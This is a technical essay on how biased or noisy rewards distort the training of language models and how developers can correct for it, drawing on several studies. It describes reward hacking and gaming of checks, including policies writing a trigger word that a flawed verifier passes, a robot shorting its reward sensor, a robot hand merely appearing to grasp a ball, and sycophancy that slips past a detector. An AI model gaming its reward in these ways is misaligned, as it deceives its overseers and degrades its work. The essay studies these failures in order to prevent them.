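All the self-rewarding methods in the table raised average accuracy but lowered the share of problems the model could solve in eight attempts. This is consistent with the policy giving more probability to answers it already favoured, including wrong ones. The accuracy gains warrant some caution, because random rewards also raised the same model's score on one of these benchmarks.

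Self-grading can work well when the vote stays fixed. Yue and Vance sampled the untrained model's answers once, then rewarded it for giving its usual answer where the samples agreed and for saying "I don't know" where they didn't. On new questions, this scored within 0.2 points out of 100 of training with the answer key, on average. The models still answered about nine in ten of the questions about former capitals they had known. Training could not change the vote, and the models could decline to answer, but the experiment doesn't show how much each helped.

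The models mostly learned when not to answer. For every hundred new questions, self-graded training turned 0.8 wrong answers into right ones and 1.1 right answers into wrong ones. In their survey, Gupta and Joshi similarly conclude that self-generated rewards could not take a model far beyond its existing knowledge, but that a small amount of outside checking closed most of the gap to verified rewards.

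## What information can remove a systematic error

A panel's scores can't reveal an error that all its judges share. Biased labels have the same limit because they reveal only the sum of the true reward and the bias. In the two-answer example, the learned scores of 1.0 and 1.1 are consistent with true rewards of 1.0 and 0.8 if the second answer is overrated by 0.3. They are equally consistent with true rewards of 1.0 and 1.1 and no bias, or with infinitely many other combinations of reward and bias.

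Comparisons also mix true quality with rater bias. If raters prefer agreement to correction 60% of the time, the log-odds of that preference, 0.405, equal the true difference in quality plus the difference in bias. Agreement may be better by 0.405, or correction may be better by 1 while raters overrate agreement by 1.405 relative to correction. A developer needs information from outside the labels to tell which explanation is right.

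### Two impossibility results and their premises

*Reinforcement Learning with a Corrupted Reward Channel* (Everitt, Krakovna and colleagues, 2017) studies agents that observe a possibly corrupted version of the true reward, where the corruption can vary by state. It proves that no agent can do well in all cases if every true reward and every corruption is possible. The proof pairs each world with another in which every true reward *r* becomes 1 − *r* and the corruption changes so that the agent observes the same rewards. The agent can't tell the two worlds apart, so if it earns 0.9 per step in one, it earns 0.1 in the other.

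Knowing that errors are rare is not enough either. Suppose 100 states might have wrong rewards, at most two of them do, high rewards are common, and the agent can move freely between states. An agent that maximizes observed reward can still lose 0.99 per step, out of a maximum reward of 1, and so can an agent that treats observed reward only as evidence about the true reward. The two errors may fall on the state that looks best and the state that looks worst, and the agent could not detect this from anything it observes.

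*Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents* (2017) reaches a similar conclusion about inferring what people want from what they do. The same behaviour fits both a person who pursues a goal well and a person who wants the opposite and gets every decision wrong. Preferring the simplest explanation doesn't help, because some badly wrong explanations are about as simple as the right one. An observer also needs an assumption about which choices are mistakes, and behaviour alone can't supply it.

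These premises describe preference labels well, but not everything the designers know. The designers' intentions define the true reward, so they can judge some answers themselves. They can also rule out some explanations of the labels in advance. For example, they know that padding should not make a wrong sum better, and that raters who do well on questions with known answers are unlikely to have all their preferences reversed. The results therefore rule out correcting a bias from the labels alone, but not correcting it with outside knowledge.

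Everitt and colleagues also describe extra data that solves their problem, namely reports about one state's reward that the agent receives while in other states. If at most *q* states give false reports, a majority vote of reports from more than 2*q* states always gives the true reward. A single report is enough if it comes from a state known to be safe. In their example, a robot finds that standing in the shower short-circuits its reward sensor and produces the maximum reward. It could learn the true reward by asking a person in the kitchen how good it is to stand in the shower.

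Information from the kitchen helps because the fault is in the shower, where the sensor gets wet. But a rater who prefers long answers is reacting to the answer itself, so the bias appears wherever and whenever they read that answer. Everitt and colleagues accept that human misjudgements probably need different assumptions.

They also offer a partial remedy for an agent that knows only how rare the errors are. The agent picks at random among all states whose observed reward is above a threshold, instead of going to the state with the highest. If at most 0.1% of states are corrupt and high rewards are common, it loses at most about 0.06 reward per step. A language model could similarly choose at random among its high-scoring answers. But this protects the model only while overrated answers are a small share of the high-scoring ones, and training against a flawed verifier can make them the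 majority.

### Correcting for known flip rates

If a verifier errs at random, a developer who knows its error rates can remove the reward bias exactly. The average observed reward is FP + *J r*, so solving for *r* gives a corrected reward:

$$\hat r = \frac{\text{observed reward} - \mathrm{FP}}{J}$$

With 20% false positives and 30% false negatives, the corrected reward is 1.6 for a pass and −0.4 for a fail. Right answers pass 70% of the time, so they average 0.7 × 1.6 − 0.3 × 0.4 = 1. Wrong answers pass 20% of the time, so they average 0.2 × 1.6 − 0.8 × 0.4 = 0.

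Shifting and rescaling the rewards in this way leaves the direction of the expected REINFORCE gradient unchanged and amplifies the noise along with the signal. A higher learning rate would have the same effect, though with a KL penalty the developer would also have to multiply β by *J*. In *Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable yet Noisy Rewards under Imperfect Verifiers*, Cai and colleagues (2025) used such a correction to recover the performance lost to random flips. Egashira and colleagues argue that the correction amounts to a change in the learning rate.

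In GRPO, dividing by the group's standard deviation cancels the correction completely. *Noise-corrected GRPO* therefore divides by an estimate of the standard deviation that the true rewards would have had. It takes the variance of the corrected rewards and subtracts the part that comes from the flips:

$$\widehat{\mathrm{Var}}(r) = \mathrm{Var}(\hat r) - \frac{\bar r\,\mathrm{FN}(1-\mathrm{FN}) + (1-\bar r)\,\mathrm{FP}(1-\mathrm{FP})}{J^2}$$

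where *r̄* is the group's mean corrected reward. This version does more than rescale, because it gives back to very easy and very hard problems the weight that random flips had taken from them.

The paper first tested the correction with artificial flips at known rates, using Dr.GRPO. With flip rates of 20% and 30%, the correction recovered 4.7 of the 8.4 points that Qwen3-0.6B had lost on grade-school mathematics. With heavier noise, it recovered 6.7 of the 27 points that Qwen3-4B had lost on a harder benchmark.

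The next test used real reward models and converted their scores to pass or fail. To estimate the error rates, the researchers set aside 20% of the training problems and altered the numbers in half the correct answers. They then counted how often each reward model passed an altered answer or failed an intact one.

| Reward model | False positives | False negatives | Policy | Accuracy without correction | With correction |
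|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama3.1-8B-ORM | 21.6% | 32.4% | Qwen3-0.6B | 72.6% | 74.9% |
| Llama3.1-8B-ORM | 21.6% | 32.4% | Llama-3.2-1B | 64.0% | 68.5% |
| AceMath-7B-RM | 2.0% | 39.2% | Qwen3-0.6B | 70.9% | 73.2% |
| AceMath-7B-RM | 2.0% | 39.2% | Llama-3.2-1B | 52.5% | 59.2% |

On programming problems, with a reward model that passed 53% of wrong programs, the gains were 1.5 points and 0.1 points.

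Some of these gains may be due to chance. According to the paper's analysis, using the corrected reward with GRPO's usual division is equivalent to making no correction. Yet when Qwen3-0.6B was trained this way, accuracy fell by 3.7 points with one reward model and rose by 0.8 with the other. If equivalent runs can differ by 3.7 points, gains of 2 or 3 points are weak evidence that the correction helps.

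The error-rate estimates were also rough. With about 750 intact and 750 altered answers, the paper's bound allows *J* to be off by up to 0.11, which is 18% to 23% of its value for these reward models. Such an error only rescales the correction, so it matters much less than whether the flips are random.

The correction does not help with a systematic error. One example is the verifier that passes every right answer and any answer containing a particular word, with a false-positive rate of 1.25% before training. The formula turns a pass into (1 − 0.0125)/0.9875, which is exactly 1, so a wrong answer with the word still gets full credit and the policy can still learn to write the word. Measuring error rates on altered copies of correct answers makes the problem harder to notice, because those copies may not contain the tricks that a policy discovers.

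Separate error rates for different kinds of answer would be more informative. *Robust LLM Evaluation with Boundedly Bad Judges* (2026) lets the judge's error rates vary across regions of the output space when estimating how well a model performs. For answers that contain the word, the false-positive rate is 100% and *J* is zero, so the formula divides by zero. The verdict on those answers carries no information about their true reward, so no formula can recover it, and the developer would have to judge them some other way.

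### A small set of trusted labels

A developer can also measure the bias directly by having experts score some of the answers with great care. Call these scores trusted labels, and suppose they equal the true reward. To estimate a policy's average true reward, the developer takes the average of *N* cheap proxy scores and adds the average gap between trusted and proxy scores on *n* other answers:

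$$\hat\mu = \frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N} \text{proxy}_i + \frac{1}{n}\sum_{j=1}^{n}\big(\text{trusted}_j - \text{proxy}_j\big)$$

The proxy terms cancel on average, which leaves the average true reward whatever the bias. Statisticians call the method prediction-powered inference. The variance of the estimate is

$$\mathrm{Var}(\hat\mu) = \frac{\mathrm{Var}(\text{proxy})}{N} + \frac{\mathrm{Var}(\text{trusted}-\text{proxy})}{n}$$

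The second term comes from errors in the proxy that vary from answer to answer, so a proxy that overrates every answer by the same amount, however large, adds nothing to it.

Suppose the trusted and proxy scores each have a variance of 1, and the gap between them has a variance of 0.25. Combining 10,000 proxy scores with 200 trusted labels gives an estimated mean with a variance of 0.0001 + 0.00125 = 0.00135, the same as using about 740 trusted labels alone.

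| Trusted labels | Proxy scores | Equivalent number of trusted labels |
|---|---|---|
| 200 | 0 | 200 |
| 200 | 10,000 | 741 |
| 200 | 1,000,000 | 799 |
| 400 | 10,000 | 1,379 |

Adding 990,000 proxy scores would improve the estimate less than adding 200 trusted labels. If the gap between the proxy and the true reward varied more than the true reward itself, the estimate would be worse than one that ignored the proxy. A weighted version avoids this by relying less on the proxy when it correlates weakly with the true reward. In this example, weighting raises the equivalent number of trusted labels from 741 to about 802.

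Dorner, Nastl and Hardt (2024), in *Limits to scalable evaluation at the frontier*, prove how far this can go when every score is right or wrong. If ρ is the correlation between trusted and proxy scores, no unbiased method of this kind can make *n* trusted labels worth more than

$$\frac{n}{1-\rho^2}$$

They then show that ρ² is at most one half if the judge is right at least half the time but no more often than the model it judges. In that case, even unlimited proxy scores can at most double the value of the trusted labels. The 3.7-fold saving in the 740-label example therefore requires a judge that makes clearly fewer mistakes than the model.

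For example, suppose a model answers 90% of questions correctly, and a judge assesses both right and wrong answers with 90% accuracy. The judge correctly rejects 9% of all answers and mistakenly rejects another 9%, so half of its rejections are errors. The squared correlation between its verdicts and the truth, ρ², is 0.39, so each trusted label used with the judge is worth at most 1.64 trusted labels used alone.

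A judge can be right most of the time and still have a *J* of zero, so high accuracy doesn't guarantee any saving.

In tests on multiple-choice questions and chatbot comparisons, Dorner and colleagues found that using a model as a judge saved less than half of the trusted labels, except when leading models judged the much weaker Llama-2-7B. Using the judge's probabilities instead of yes-or-no verdicts helped a little. The maximum saving is also higher when judging is easier than answering. If the judge makes a quarter as many mistakes as the model, it can cut the number of trusted labels needed by at most a factor of eight. The theorem applies to human judges too, so majority labels from crowdworkers who are less accurate than the model would save at most half of the trusted labels.

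Training needs an estimate of the gradient instead of the average score, and the same construction works. With *s* again standing for ∇ log π(*y* | *x*),

$$\hat g = \frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N} \text{proxy}_i\, s_i + \frac{1}{n}\sum_{j=1}^{n}\big(\text{trusted}_j - \text{proxy}_j\big)\, s_j$$

The first average tends to the true gradient plus the bias gradient, and the second tends to minus the bias gradient. In the two-answer example, these are −0.025 and +0.075, which add up to the true gradient of 0.05. If the reward model gives fixed scores and *N* is very large, nine trusted labels make the step go in the right direction 98% of the time. A real model has billions of parameters and many biases, so it would need far more labels. The factor of two may not carry over exactly, because the gradient is a different average from the one in the theorem.

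*Robust Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback for Large Language Models Fine-Tuning* (Ye, Zhou and colleagues, 2025) uses a similar construction to train on preferences. Its method first trains a flexible model to predict human choices. It then computes the usual loss on human-labelled pairs, subtracts the loss that the model's predictions imply for those pairs, and adds the loss they imply for many newly generated pairs. On Anthropic's public preference dataset, the resulting policy's responses beat those of nine other methods 53% to 98% of the time. But the method treats the human labels as the trusted ones, so it reduces variance and keeps whatever bias the raters have. To remove rater bias, a developer would need to replace those labels with more careful ones.

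Trusted labels also have to come from the policy's current answers. If 1% of answers contain a trigger that the reward model overrates, a random sample of 200 has a 13% chance of missing it. Once training has spread the trigger to a fifth of the answers, a new sample of the same size would contain about 40 cases, but labels collected before training would still show almost none. And if the experts share the raters' taste for long answers, the estimate converges on the experts' preferences, which include the same bias.

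### Occasional use of a true verifier

A simpler way to use expensive judgements is to train on them occasionally. Egashira and colleagues tested this on their arithmetic problems by alternating between a flawed verifier and an exact one.

When the flaw alone would have caused a plateau, using the exact verifier at one step in ten was mostly enough, and training looked delayed instead of stalled. With the "python" flaw, which causes collapse, this only slowed the collapse slightly. Preventing it required the exact verifier at every second step, or 64,000 exact verdicts over a full run instead of 12,800.

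In most cases the policy kept writing the trigger, and the flawed verifier ended up passing every answer. The flawed verifier then gave GRPO no training signal, so the exact verifier determined what the policy learned, even though it graded only a tenth of the answers. The policy learned to write the trigger and also do the arithmetic correctly.

In a collapse, the flawed verifier reinforces the harmful behaviour before the exact verifier has much effect. If wrong "python" answers pass nine times in ten, they still earn an average reward of 0.9. If the exact verifier scores half the steps, these answers earn 0.5 on average. The models also stopped exploiting the flaw at that level when the verifier itself was unreliable.

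Alternation therefore uses trusted judgements less efficiently than the gradient estimator above. If the trusted verifier scores one step in ten, 90% of the reward bias remains in the average reward, whereas the estimator would subtract all of it. Alternation is simpler, because the developer changes only which verifier scores each step. However, it requires a verifier that can score whole batches of answers correctly. Arithmetic has one, but for open-ended answers the developer would have to pay experts to score them.

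### A penalty on a named bias

If a developer knows what the bias favours, it can subtract a penalty for that feature. Shapira and colleagues work out the smallest penalty that stops training from increasing sycophancy. Let *A* be 1 if an answer agrees with the user and 0 if it doesn't. On prompts where the user states a false belief, the corrected reward is

$$r(x,y) - \lambda\,A(x,y), \qquad \lambda = \max\left\{0,\ \frac{1}{\kappa}\log\frac{m_1}{m_0}\right\}$$

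where κ is the optimization strength, and *m*<sub>1</sub> and *m*<sub>0</sub> are the averages of *e*<sup>κ*r*</sup> over the starting model's agreeing and correcting answers. Of all the policies that agree with false beliefs no more often than the starting model, training on this reward gives the one closest to the policy that the uncorrected reward would produce. It therefore changes as little else as possible.

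In the example where raters prefer agreement 60% of the time, the penalty equals the learned gap of 0.405. Agreement stays at its starting level of 20% instead of rising to 65%. It doesn't fall below 20% because the penalty is based only on the knowledge that agreement with a false belief should not increase. If the correction were better by 1, an unbiased reward at the same strength would bring agreement below 0.2%. Reaching that level would require knowing the size of the bias.

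The penalty requires an agreement detector and a way to tell which prompts contain a false belief. Without the second, it would also penalize the model for agreeing with users who are right. Using a separate λ for each prompt is impractical, so Shapira and colleagues suggest a single value that holds agreement steady on average, though agreement can still rise on some prompts and fall on others.

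They warn that agreement is often implicit, as when an answer includes only the facts that suit the user, and that training may exploit whatever the detector misses. Even a small gap in detection can matter a lot. Suppose 20% of answers agree with the user at the start, and the detector catches nine out of ten of these. Then 18% of answers agree openly and 2% agree in a way the detector misses. The table shows the best policy with a penalty of 0.405 on detected agreement.

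| Optimization strength | Agreement the detector sees | Actual agreement |
|---|---|---|
| Before training | 18% | 20% |
| 5 | 16% | 29% |
| 20 | 0.3% | 99% |

The detector shows an improvement while sycophancy gets worse. A developer would need a different check to notice this, such as having people read a sample of answers.

Shapira and colleagues did not test their minimal penalty. They cite Papadatos and Freedman (2024), who subtracted a measure of agreement from the reward and found that best-of-*n* sampling then chose fewer sycophantic answers. It remains unknown whether their minimal penalty preserves more of RLHF's benefits than cruder penalties do.

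### Modelling what the rater believes

Some raters want the right thing but are mistaken about what they see. In an early RLHF experiment, a simulated robot hand was supposed to grasp a ball. Raters watching a video sometimes gave positive feedback when the hand was only between the ball and the camera, because it appeared to be grasping the ball. Lang and Forré (2025) propose treating the feedback as a judgment of what the rater believed had happened, in *Modeling Human Beliefs about AI Behavior for Scalable Oversight*. The positive rating is then evidence that grasping is good, and training can reward actual grasping.

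They assume that a rater values certain features, such as correctness, and judges an answer by how strongly each feature seems to be present. If *w*<sub>*k*</sub> is the value of feature *k*, then

$$\text{feedback} = \sum_k w_k \times \text{believed strength of } k, \qquad \text{true reward} = \sum_k w_k \times \text{actual strength of } k$$

A developer who knows the believed strengths can solve the left-hand equation for the values and put them into the right-hand one.

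For example, suppose a rater gives 0.92 to a confident but wrong answer and 0.60 to a hesitant but right one, and both answers are perfectly clear. The rater is 90% sure that the confident answer is correct and 50% sure of the hesitant one. The 0.4 difference in belief accounts for the 0.32 difference in the ratings, so correctness is worth 0.32/0.4 = 0.8 and clarity is worth the remaining 0.2. The confident answer's true reward is therefore 0.2 and the hesitant answer's is 1.0, which reverses the ranking.

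This works only if the rater's beliefs vary enough to separate the features. If the rater always found answers exactly as clear as they looked correct, we could learn only the combined value of clarity and correctness from the ratings. Lang and Forré prove that the ambiguity disappears when the linear span of the rater's beliefs includes every combination of features that can occur.

The paper acknowledges that nobody can write down a person's features and beliefs exactly. A developer could instead use a broader model, as long as it can represent every combination of values and feedback that the true model allows and leaves no ambiguity about which values produced the feedback. The paper suggests building such a model from the internal representations of a large language model, but it is theoretical and doesn't test this.

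The method needs a lot of outside information. To correct the confident answer's score, the developer has to know both that the rater was fooled and that the answer was wrong. Someone who can tell right answers from wrong ones could often reward correctness directly. The method is more useful when the facts are easy to check but their importance depends on human values. The robot hand is one such case, because a simulator records whether the hand is holding the ball.

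The method also treats the rater's values as the standard. If a rater knows an answer is flattery and likes it anyway, the method has no false belief to correct, so it would train the policy to flatter.

### Asking different questions

Asking a rater the same question again repeats a systematic error, but asking a different question may avoid it. This is one motivation for debate, a method that Geoffrey Irving, Paul Christiano and Dario Amodei proposed in 2018, in which two AI systems argue for opposite answers in front of a human judge. In some versions, the systems break the dispute into smaller and smaller claims, so that the judge only has to answer simple questions at the end.

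Debate can still fail if people get some of the simple questions wrong. One proposal to guard against this requires that people be wrong on at most a small fraction ε of questions, but nobody needs to know which ones. One debater, Alice, defends a claim, and the other, Bob, attacks it. Bob may choose a rule that rejects human answers on up to a fraction ε of questions, and he may replace the rejected answers with anything he likes.

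Alice then wins only if her argument survives every set of replacements Bob is allowed to make. Bob can overturn a case that rests on a single human answer, but if three separate lines of argument support the claim and he can replace answers in only two of them, Alice wins. The protocol therefore accepts a claim only when no small set of human errors could have produced the verdict.

Bob's rule has to cover every possible question, so it would be far too long to write down. In practice, the system could save a frozen copy of Bob and ask it separately, for each question, whether to reject the human answer. Sampling questions at random would show whether the copy rejects more than its share.

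The main difficulty is choosing the set of questions on which to measure how often people are wrong. People may be wrong on only 1% of the questions they ordinarily meet, but debaters trained to win may steer towards questions that otherwise almost never come up. People could be wrong on most of those and still have an error rate of 1% on ordinary questions. A verifier has the same problem if its error rate is low on a policy's early answers and high on its later ones.

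Developers could avoid this by running the debates and measuring errors on the questions that debaters actually ask. But they would then have to assume that people are rarely wrong on those unusual questions, and they have less experience to support that assumption.

The protocol can also be too strict. If a claim concerns one obscure chemical, the questions relevant to it might make up far less than 1% of the total. Bob could then reject the answers to all of them, and Alice would lose even if she were right.

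Developers also have to choose ε, and measuring people's error rate requires correct answers to compare with. For some questions, experts with plenty of time could provide them. Where nobody can, developers could raise ε until debates stop settling useful questions, then lower it a little. This would give as much protection as the task allows, but it wouldn't show that people's actual error rate is below ε.

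## Dividing a feedback budget between more labels and better labels

A developer with a fixed budget must choose between many quick labels and fewer careful ones. If the two kinds differ only in random noise, the best price per label is the same at every budget, but if the quick labels are also more biased, the best price depends on the budget.

### Choosing a price when errors are random

Timor and colleagues solve the problem for random noise. Suppose scoring one rollout costs *c*, and each score has fresh noise with mean zero and variance *v*(*c*). A budget *B* then pays for *K* = *B*/*c* rollouts. The variance that the noise adds to the estimated gradient is proportional to

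$$\frac{v(c)}{K} = \frac{c\,v(c)}{B}$$

The best price is therefore the one with the smallest product *c* × *v*(*c*). The budget *B* only divides this product, so it doesn't affect which price is best. A developer with ten times the money should buy ten times as many labels of the same kind.

Timor and colleagues consider three ways a label's noise might fall as its price rises. One is a power law, *v*(*c*) = *A*/*c*<sup>*p*</sup>. If *p* = 2, doubling the price quarters the variance of each label and halves the number of labels the budget buys, so the variance of the average halves, and the developer should buy the most careful labels available. If *p* = 0.5, doubling the price raises the variance of the average by 41%, so the cheapest labels are best.

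At *p* = 1, the price makes no difference. This is the case when a developer pays for accuracy by averaging independent raters, because three raters on one answer remove as much noise per dollar as one rater on each of three answers. Spreading the raters across three answers also samples more answers, so it is better as long as generating answers costs almost nothing.

In the bounded case, the noise falls in a straight line and reaches zero at some price *c*<sub>max</sub>:

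$$v(c) = v_0\left(1 - \frac{c}{c_{\max}}\right)$$

With *v*<sub>0</sub> = 4 and *c*<sub>max</sub> = 10, the product is 3.6 at a price of 1, rises to 10 at a price of 5, and falls to zero at a price of 10. It also approaches zero as the price approaches zero, because the budget then buys an unlimited number of labels. Labels of medium quality are therefore the worst purchase. Real labels have a minimum price, so in practice noise-free labels are the best purchase.

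In the last case, each label has a noise floor *f* that remains at any price, so *v*(*c*) = *f* + *A*/*c*. The product *c v*(*c*) is *f c* + *A*, which rises with the price, so the developer should buy the cheapest labels. The floor is not a reason to buy better labels, because it is random noise in each label and averaging reduces it. Suppose *f* = 1, *A* = 9 and the budget is 100. A hundred labels at a price of 1 have a variance of 10 each, and their average has a variance of 0.1. Ten labels at a price of 10 have a variance of 1.9 each, and their average has a variance of 0.19.

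This advice leaves out the cost of generating answers. If each answer costs *g* to generate, the best price per label with a noise floor becomes √(*gA*/*f*), which is 3 in the example when *g* = 1. Generation is cheap for a short chat reply but can be expensive for an agent that works for hours. When it is expensive, careful scoring is a better use of money.

### When cheap labels are also more biased

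Timor and colleagues treat bias in a separate theorem, as something that extra rollouts cannot remove, and leave it out of the budget problem. The following extension is new here and does not come from their paper. It lets the bias depend on the price as well. If δ(*c*) is the length of the bias gradient for labels at price *c*, the mean squared error of the estimated gradient is

$$\frac{c\,v(c)}{B} + \delta(c)^2$$

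To keep the numbers simple, this formula leaves out the randomness of sampling answers and sets the average squared length of ∇ log π to 1.

Suppose cheap labels cost 1, with a variance of 4 and a bias gradient of 0.2. Careful labels cost 10, with a variance of 1 and a bias gradient of 0.05. The errors are

$$\text{cheap: } \frac{4}{B} + 0.04, \qquad \text{careful: } \frac{10}{B} + 0.0025$$

| Budget | Error with cheap labels | Error with careful labels |
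|---|---|---|
| 100 | 0.080 | 0.1025 |
| 160 | 0.065 | 0.065 |
| 1,000 | 0.044 | 0.0125 |
| 10,000 | 0.0404 | 0.0035 |

The cheap labels are better below a budget of 160, because the few careful labels it would buy are too noisy, and the careful labels are better above it. At a budget of 1,000, bias makes up 91% of the cheap labels' error, and buying more of them would not reduce that part. A developer who looked only at noise would compare 4 with 10 and buy cheap labels at every budget.

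Bias matters more relative to noise as the budget grows. If the bias gradients were half as large, the crossover would move from 160 to 640. If careful raters had the same bias as quick ones, there would be no crossover, and the extra money spent on them would be wasted.

A range of prices gives the same lesson. Take the case with a noise floor, where noise alone favours the cheapest labels, and suppose that the bias gradient shrinks in proportion to 1/*c*, so that δ(*c*) = *D*/*c*. The best price is now

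$$c = \left(\frac{2D^2B}{f}\right)^{1/3}$$

With eight times the budget, the developer should pay twice as much per label and buy four times as many.

Fresh noise also averages out over a whole training run, so the relevant budget is closer to the run's total, which further favours careful labels. The trade-off is similar for the comparisons used to train a reward model, except that estimation error replaces rollout noise.

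Extra effort per label can also reduce an error that a larger dataset would reduce anyway. In *Reward Learning from Best-of-N Preference Data* (2026), the annotator picks the best of *N* answers, and a larger *N* improves the quality of each comparison. The paper recommends a large *N* when human labels are scarce, and a small *N* with more comparisons when a language model can label them cheaply. The pattern for bias is the reverse, because a larger dataset does not reduce it.

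### Human and synthetic data at equal cost

A preference label costs far less from a language model than from a person. *Balancing the Budget* (2025) cites a cost of $0.67 for a human label and calculates $0.0011 for one from GPT-4o, a ratio of about 600 to 1.

Banerjee, Mendes and colleagues (2026), in *Human or Synthetic?*, compared human-labelled and synthetic preference pairs at equal cost. They trained three models of 7 to 8 billion parameters on the pairs, without a separate reward model. They priced a human-labelled pair at $1.30 and a synthetic pair at about $0.01 for helpfulness and $0.02 for summaries. One language model wrote the answers in the synthetic pairs and another judged them. A third compared the trained models' answers with reference answers.

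On helpfulness, most of the improvement from synthetic data came within the first few hundred dollars of spending, after which results levelled off. The best human data, HelpSteer3, made little difference at budgets up to $1,000, which bought at most 769 pairs, but at $13,000 it beat the best synthetic result for two of the three models. On summaries, human data never matched synthetic data. Llama-3.1-8B won 59% of its comparisons after training on $13,000 of human data, and 72% after training on the best synthetic set.

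The helpfulness results follow the same pattern as the two-label example, but bias is not the only possible explanation for the plateau. All the synthetic answers came from one small model, and too much training on them hurt performance. At $1,000, Olmo-3-7B's win rate fell from 88% to 79%, while the share of its answers that broke off mid-sentence rose from 5.5% to 17.5%. The human and synthetic sets also contained different prompts and answers, so the comparison does not isolate the effect of the labels.

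Judging accounted for 98.5% of the cost of the synthetic helpfulness data, because the judge gave 32 verdicts on every pair and the majority became the label. On average, a single verdict would have matched the majority 92% of the time. Repeating the verdicts removed the judge's inconsistency but not its systematic preferences.

Splitting the budget between the two sources did not give the benefits of both. In the two-label example, spending 500 on each kind buys 500 cheap labels and 50 careful ones. If both biases point the same way, the average of all 550 has an error of 0.0415, hardly better than cheap labels alone. Banerjee and colleagues spent 95% to 99% of a $13,000 budget on human data and the rest on synthetic data. In nearly every case, the average result was worse than with the better source alone. Even with 95% of the budget spent on human data, the helpfulness data had almost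 seven synthetic pairs for each human one. Some mixtures did worse than either source, which simple averaging does not explain. The estimators in the previous section avoid this problem because they use careful labels to subtract the bias of the cheap ones.

Human data can also be worse. SHP, a large public dataset, infers preferences from the scores of Reddit comments. All three models performed worse after training on it than before, and filtering the data did not close the gap to HelpSteer3. In *WorldPM*, Wang and colleagues also found large differences between forums. They trained a separate reward model on 800,000 pairs from each site and tested it on RM-Bench, which measures whether a reward model can tell substance from style. The model trained on StackExchange votes scored 72.5%, and the one trained on Reddit votes scored 60.7%.

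### Gains from curation

In *Skywork-Reward-V2*, Liu, Zeng and colleagues (2025) collected 40 million preference pairs from public sources and used 26 million after curation. People checked a small part of the data, and language models labelled much more using similar human-checked examples. Reward models then filtered the rest.

In experiments on an early version of the dataset with 16 million pairs, adding 12 million uncurated pairs made the reward model no better than one trained on the starting data alone, while adding curated pairs kept improving it. About 290,000 curated pairs, 1.8% of the 16 million, were enough for a reward model with 8 billion parameters to beat the previous best open one, which had 70 billion.

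Another experiment kept the same annotators and changed what they had to work with. The scores are averages over benchmarks.

| What the annotators had | Reward model's score |
|---|---|
| (starting data only) | 71.0 |
| The conversation and two answers | 71.4 |
| Also a description of the task and guidelines for judging it | 72.1 |
| Also a checking procedure with search engines and language models | 74.2 |

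Each group of annotations covered a different subset of pairs, and the subsets differed by up to 0.6 points. The gain of 0.4 from quick judgements could therefore be chance, but the gain of 3.2 from full checking is too large to be chance. Checking may have removed errors that recur across quick judgements, though it may also have reduced random errors.

Liu and colleagues also reversed the labels on pairs that their filters had discarded and added these pairs to the training data. The average score rose from 85.8 to 88.6. Random labels would carry no information even when reversed, so the discarded labels were apparently wrong more often than right by the benchmarks' standard.

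A simpler form of curation keeps only clear-cut pairs. In *Data with High and Consistent Preference Difference Are Better for Reward Model*, Lin, Lu and colleagues (2025) calculate that if between 30% and 70% of raters prefer the first answer in a pair, estimating that share to within 10 percentage points, with 95% confidence, takes 81 to 97 ratings. They instead trained a first reward model and kept the pairs whose two answers it scored furthest apart. The better quality of the data offset the smaller amount, and sometimes outweighed it.

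This filter deals with noisy labels, but it could preserve a bias. If raters reliably prefer long answers, the first reward model learns to separate long answers from short ones. The filter would then keep pairs in which a long, worse answer won, because they would look clear-cut.

### A test set with the same bias

Whether better labels are worth their price depends on how the developer measures improvement. Developers usually test a reward model's accuracy on comparisons held out of training. This test catches a model that has memorized its raters' random mistakes, because new labels contain different mistakes, but it misses a bias that the same raters bring to both the training and test labels.

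Suppose that on 80% of the test pairs, raters choose the better answer 90% of the time. On the other 20%, the worse answer is longer, and raters choose the better one only 40% of the time. The table compares three reward models that all rank the first group correctly.

| On the other 20% of pairs, the reward model | Agreement with held-out labels | Pairs ranked correctly |
|---|---|---|
| Guesses | 82% | 90% |
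| Prefers the longer answer, as most raters do | 84% | 80% |
| Prefers the better answer | 80% | 100% |

A model that starts by guessing and then learns the raters' taste gains 2 points of held-out accuracy and loses 10 points of true accuracy. The perfect model has the lowest held-out accuracy of the three. A larger test set makes choosing the wrong model more likely. With 100 test pairs, 20 of them from the second group, the model that prefers length scores higher than the perfect one 76% of the time, and with 1,000 pairs, 99.8% of the time. Splitting the data differently would not help, because every split contains labels from the same raters.

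The studies of preference data differ in how well they could detect such a bias.

| Study | Source of the test labels | Could it detect a shared bias? |
|---|---|---|
| Aouad and colleagues | The same reward model that labelled the training data | No |
| *WorldPM*, validation set | Votes from the same site | No |
| *WorldPM*, other tests | Known answers, planted errors, and other raters | Yes for factual errors, partly for matters of taste |
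| *Skywork-Reward-V2* | Benchmarks, some with known answers or controlled styles | Yes for correctness and some styles, partly for other tastes |
| *Human or Synthetic?* | A language model | Only if that model does not share the bias |

In *WorldPM*, as data and model size grew, the reward models exaggerated voters' preference for long answers less, and their accuracy on held-out votes rose. But the held-out votes reflect the same preference, so higher accuracy does not show that the reward is unbiased.

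*Human or Synthetic?* checked its judge against labels from two of its researchers on 50 comparisons per task. On helpfulness, they agreed with the judge 72% and 76% of the time, and with each other 80% of the time. A check this small could miss a moderate bias, and it would miss any bias they shared with the judge.

### Measurements that would reveal it

One remedy is to report accuracy separately for pairs in which a suspected feature favours the better answer and pairs in which it favours the worse one. RM-Bench does this for style. An older Skywork reward model with 27 billion parameters scored 94.3% on RewardBench, a widely used general benchmark. On RM-Bench, it ranked 88.9% of pairs correctly when the better answer had the more attractive style, but only 42.1% when the worse answer did, which is below the 50% expected from guessing. The new 8-billion-parameter model scored 97.0% and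 86.5% on the same two groups.

Test labels from a more careful source can also help. When Wang and colleagues adjusted their evaluation for length and formatting, results changed considerably on crowdsourced and GPT-4 labels but hardly at all on labels from trained annotators. This suggests that style had influenced the crowdsourced and GPT-4 labels more.

A developer can also estimate how much each feature adds to the reward. In *SEAL*, Revel, Cargnelutti and colleagues (2025) had GPT-4 tag the dialogues in Anthropic's public preference dataset for 19 features, of which only helpfulness and harmlessness were intended targets, and then regressed a reward model's scores on these tags. With the other tagged features held equal, harmless text scored 2.09 points higher than harmful text, and eloquent text 0.81 points higher than text that was not. Such a regression can mislead if eloquent answers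 are also better in ways that nobody tagged.

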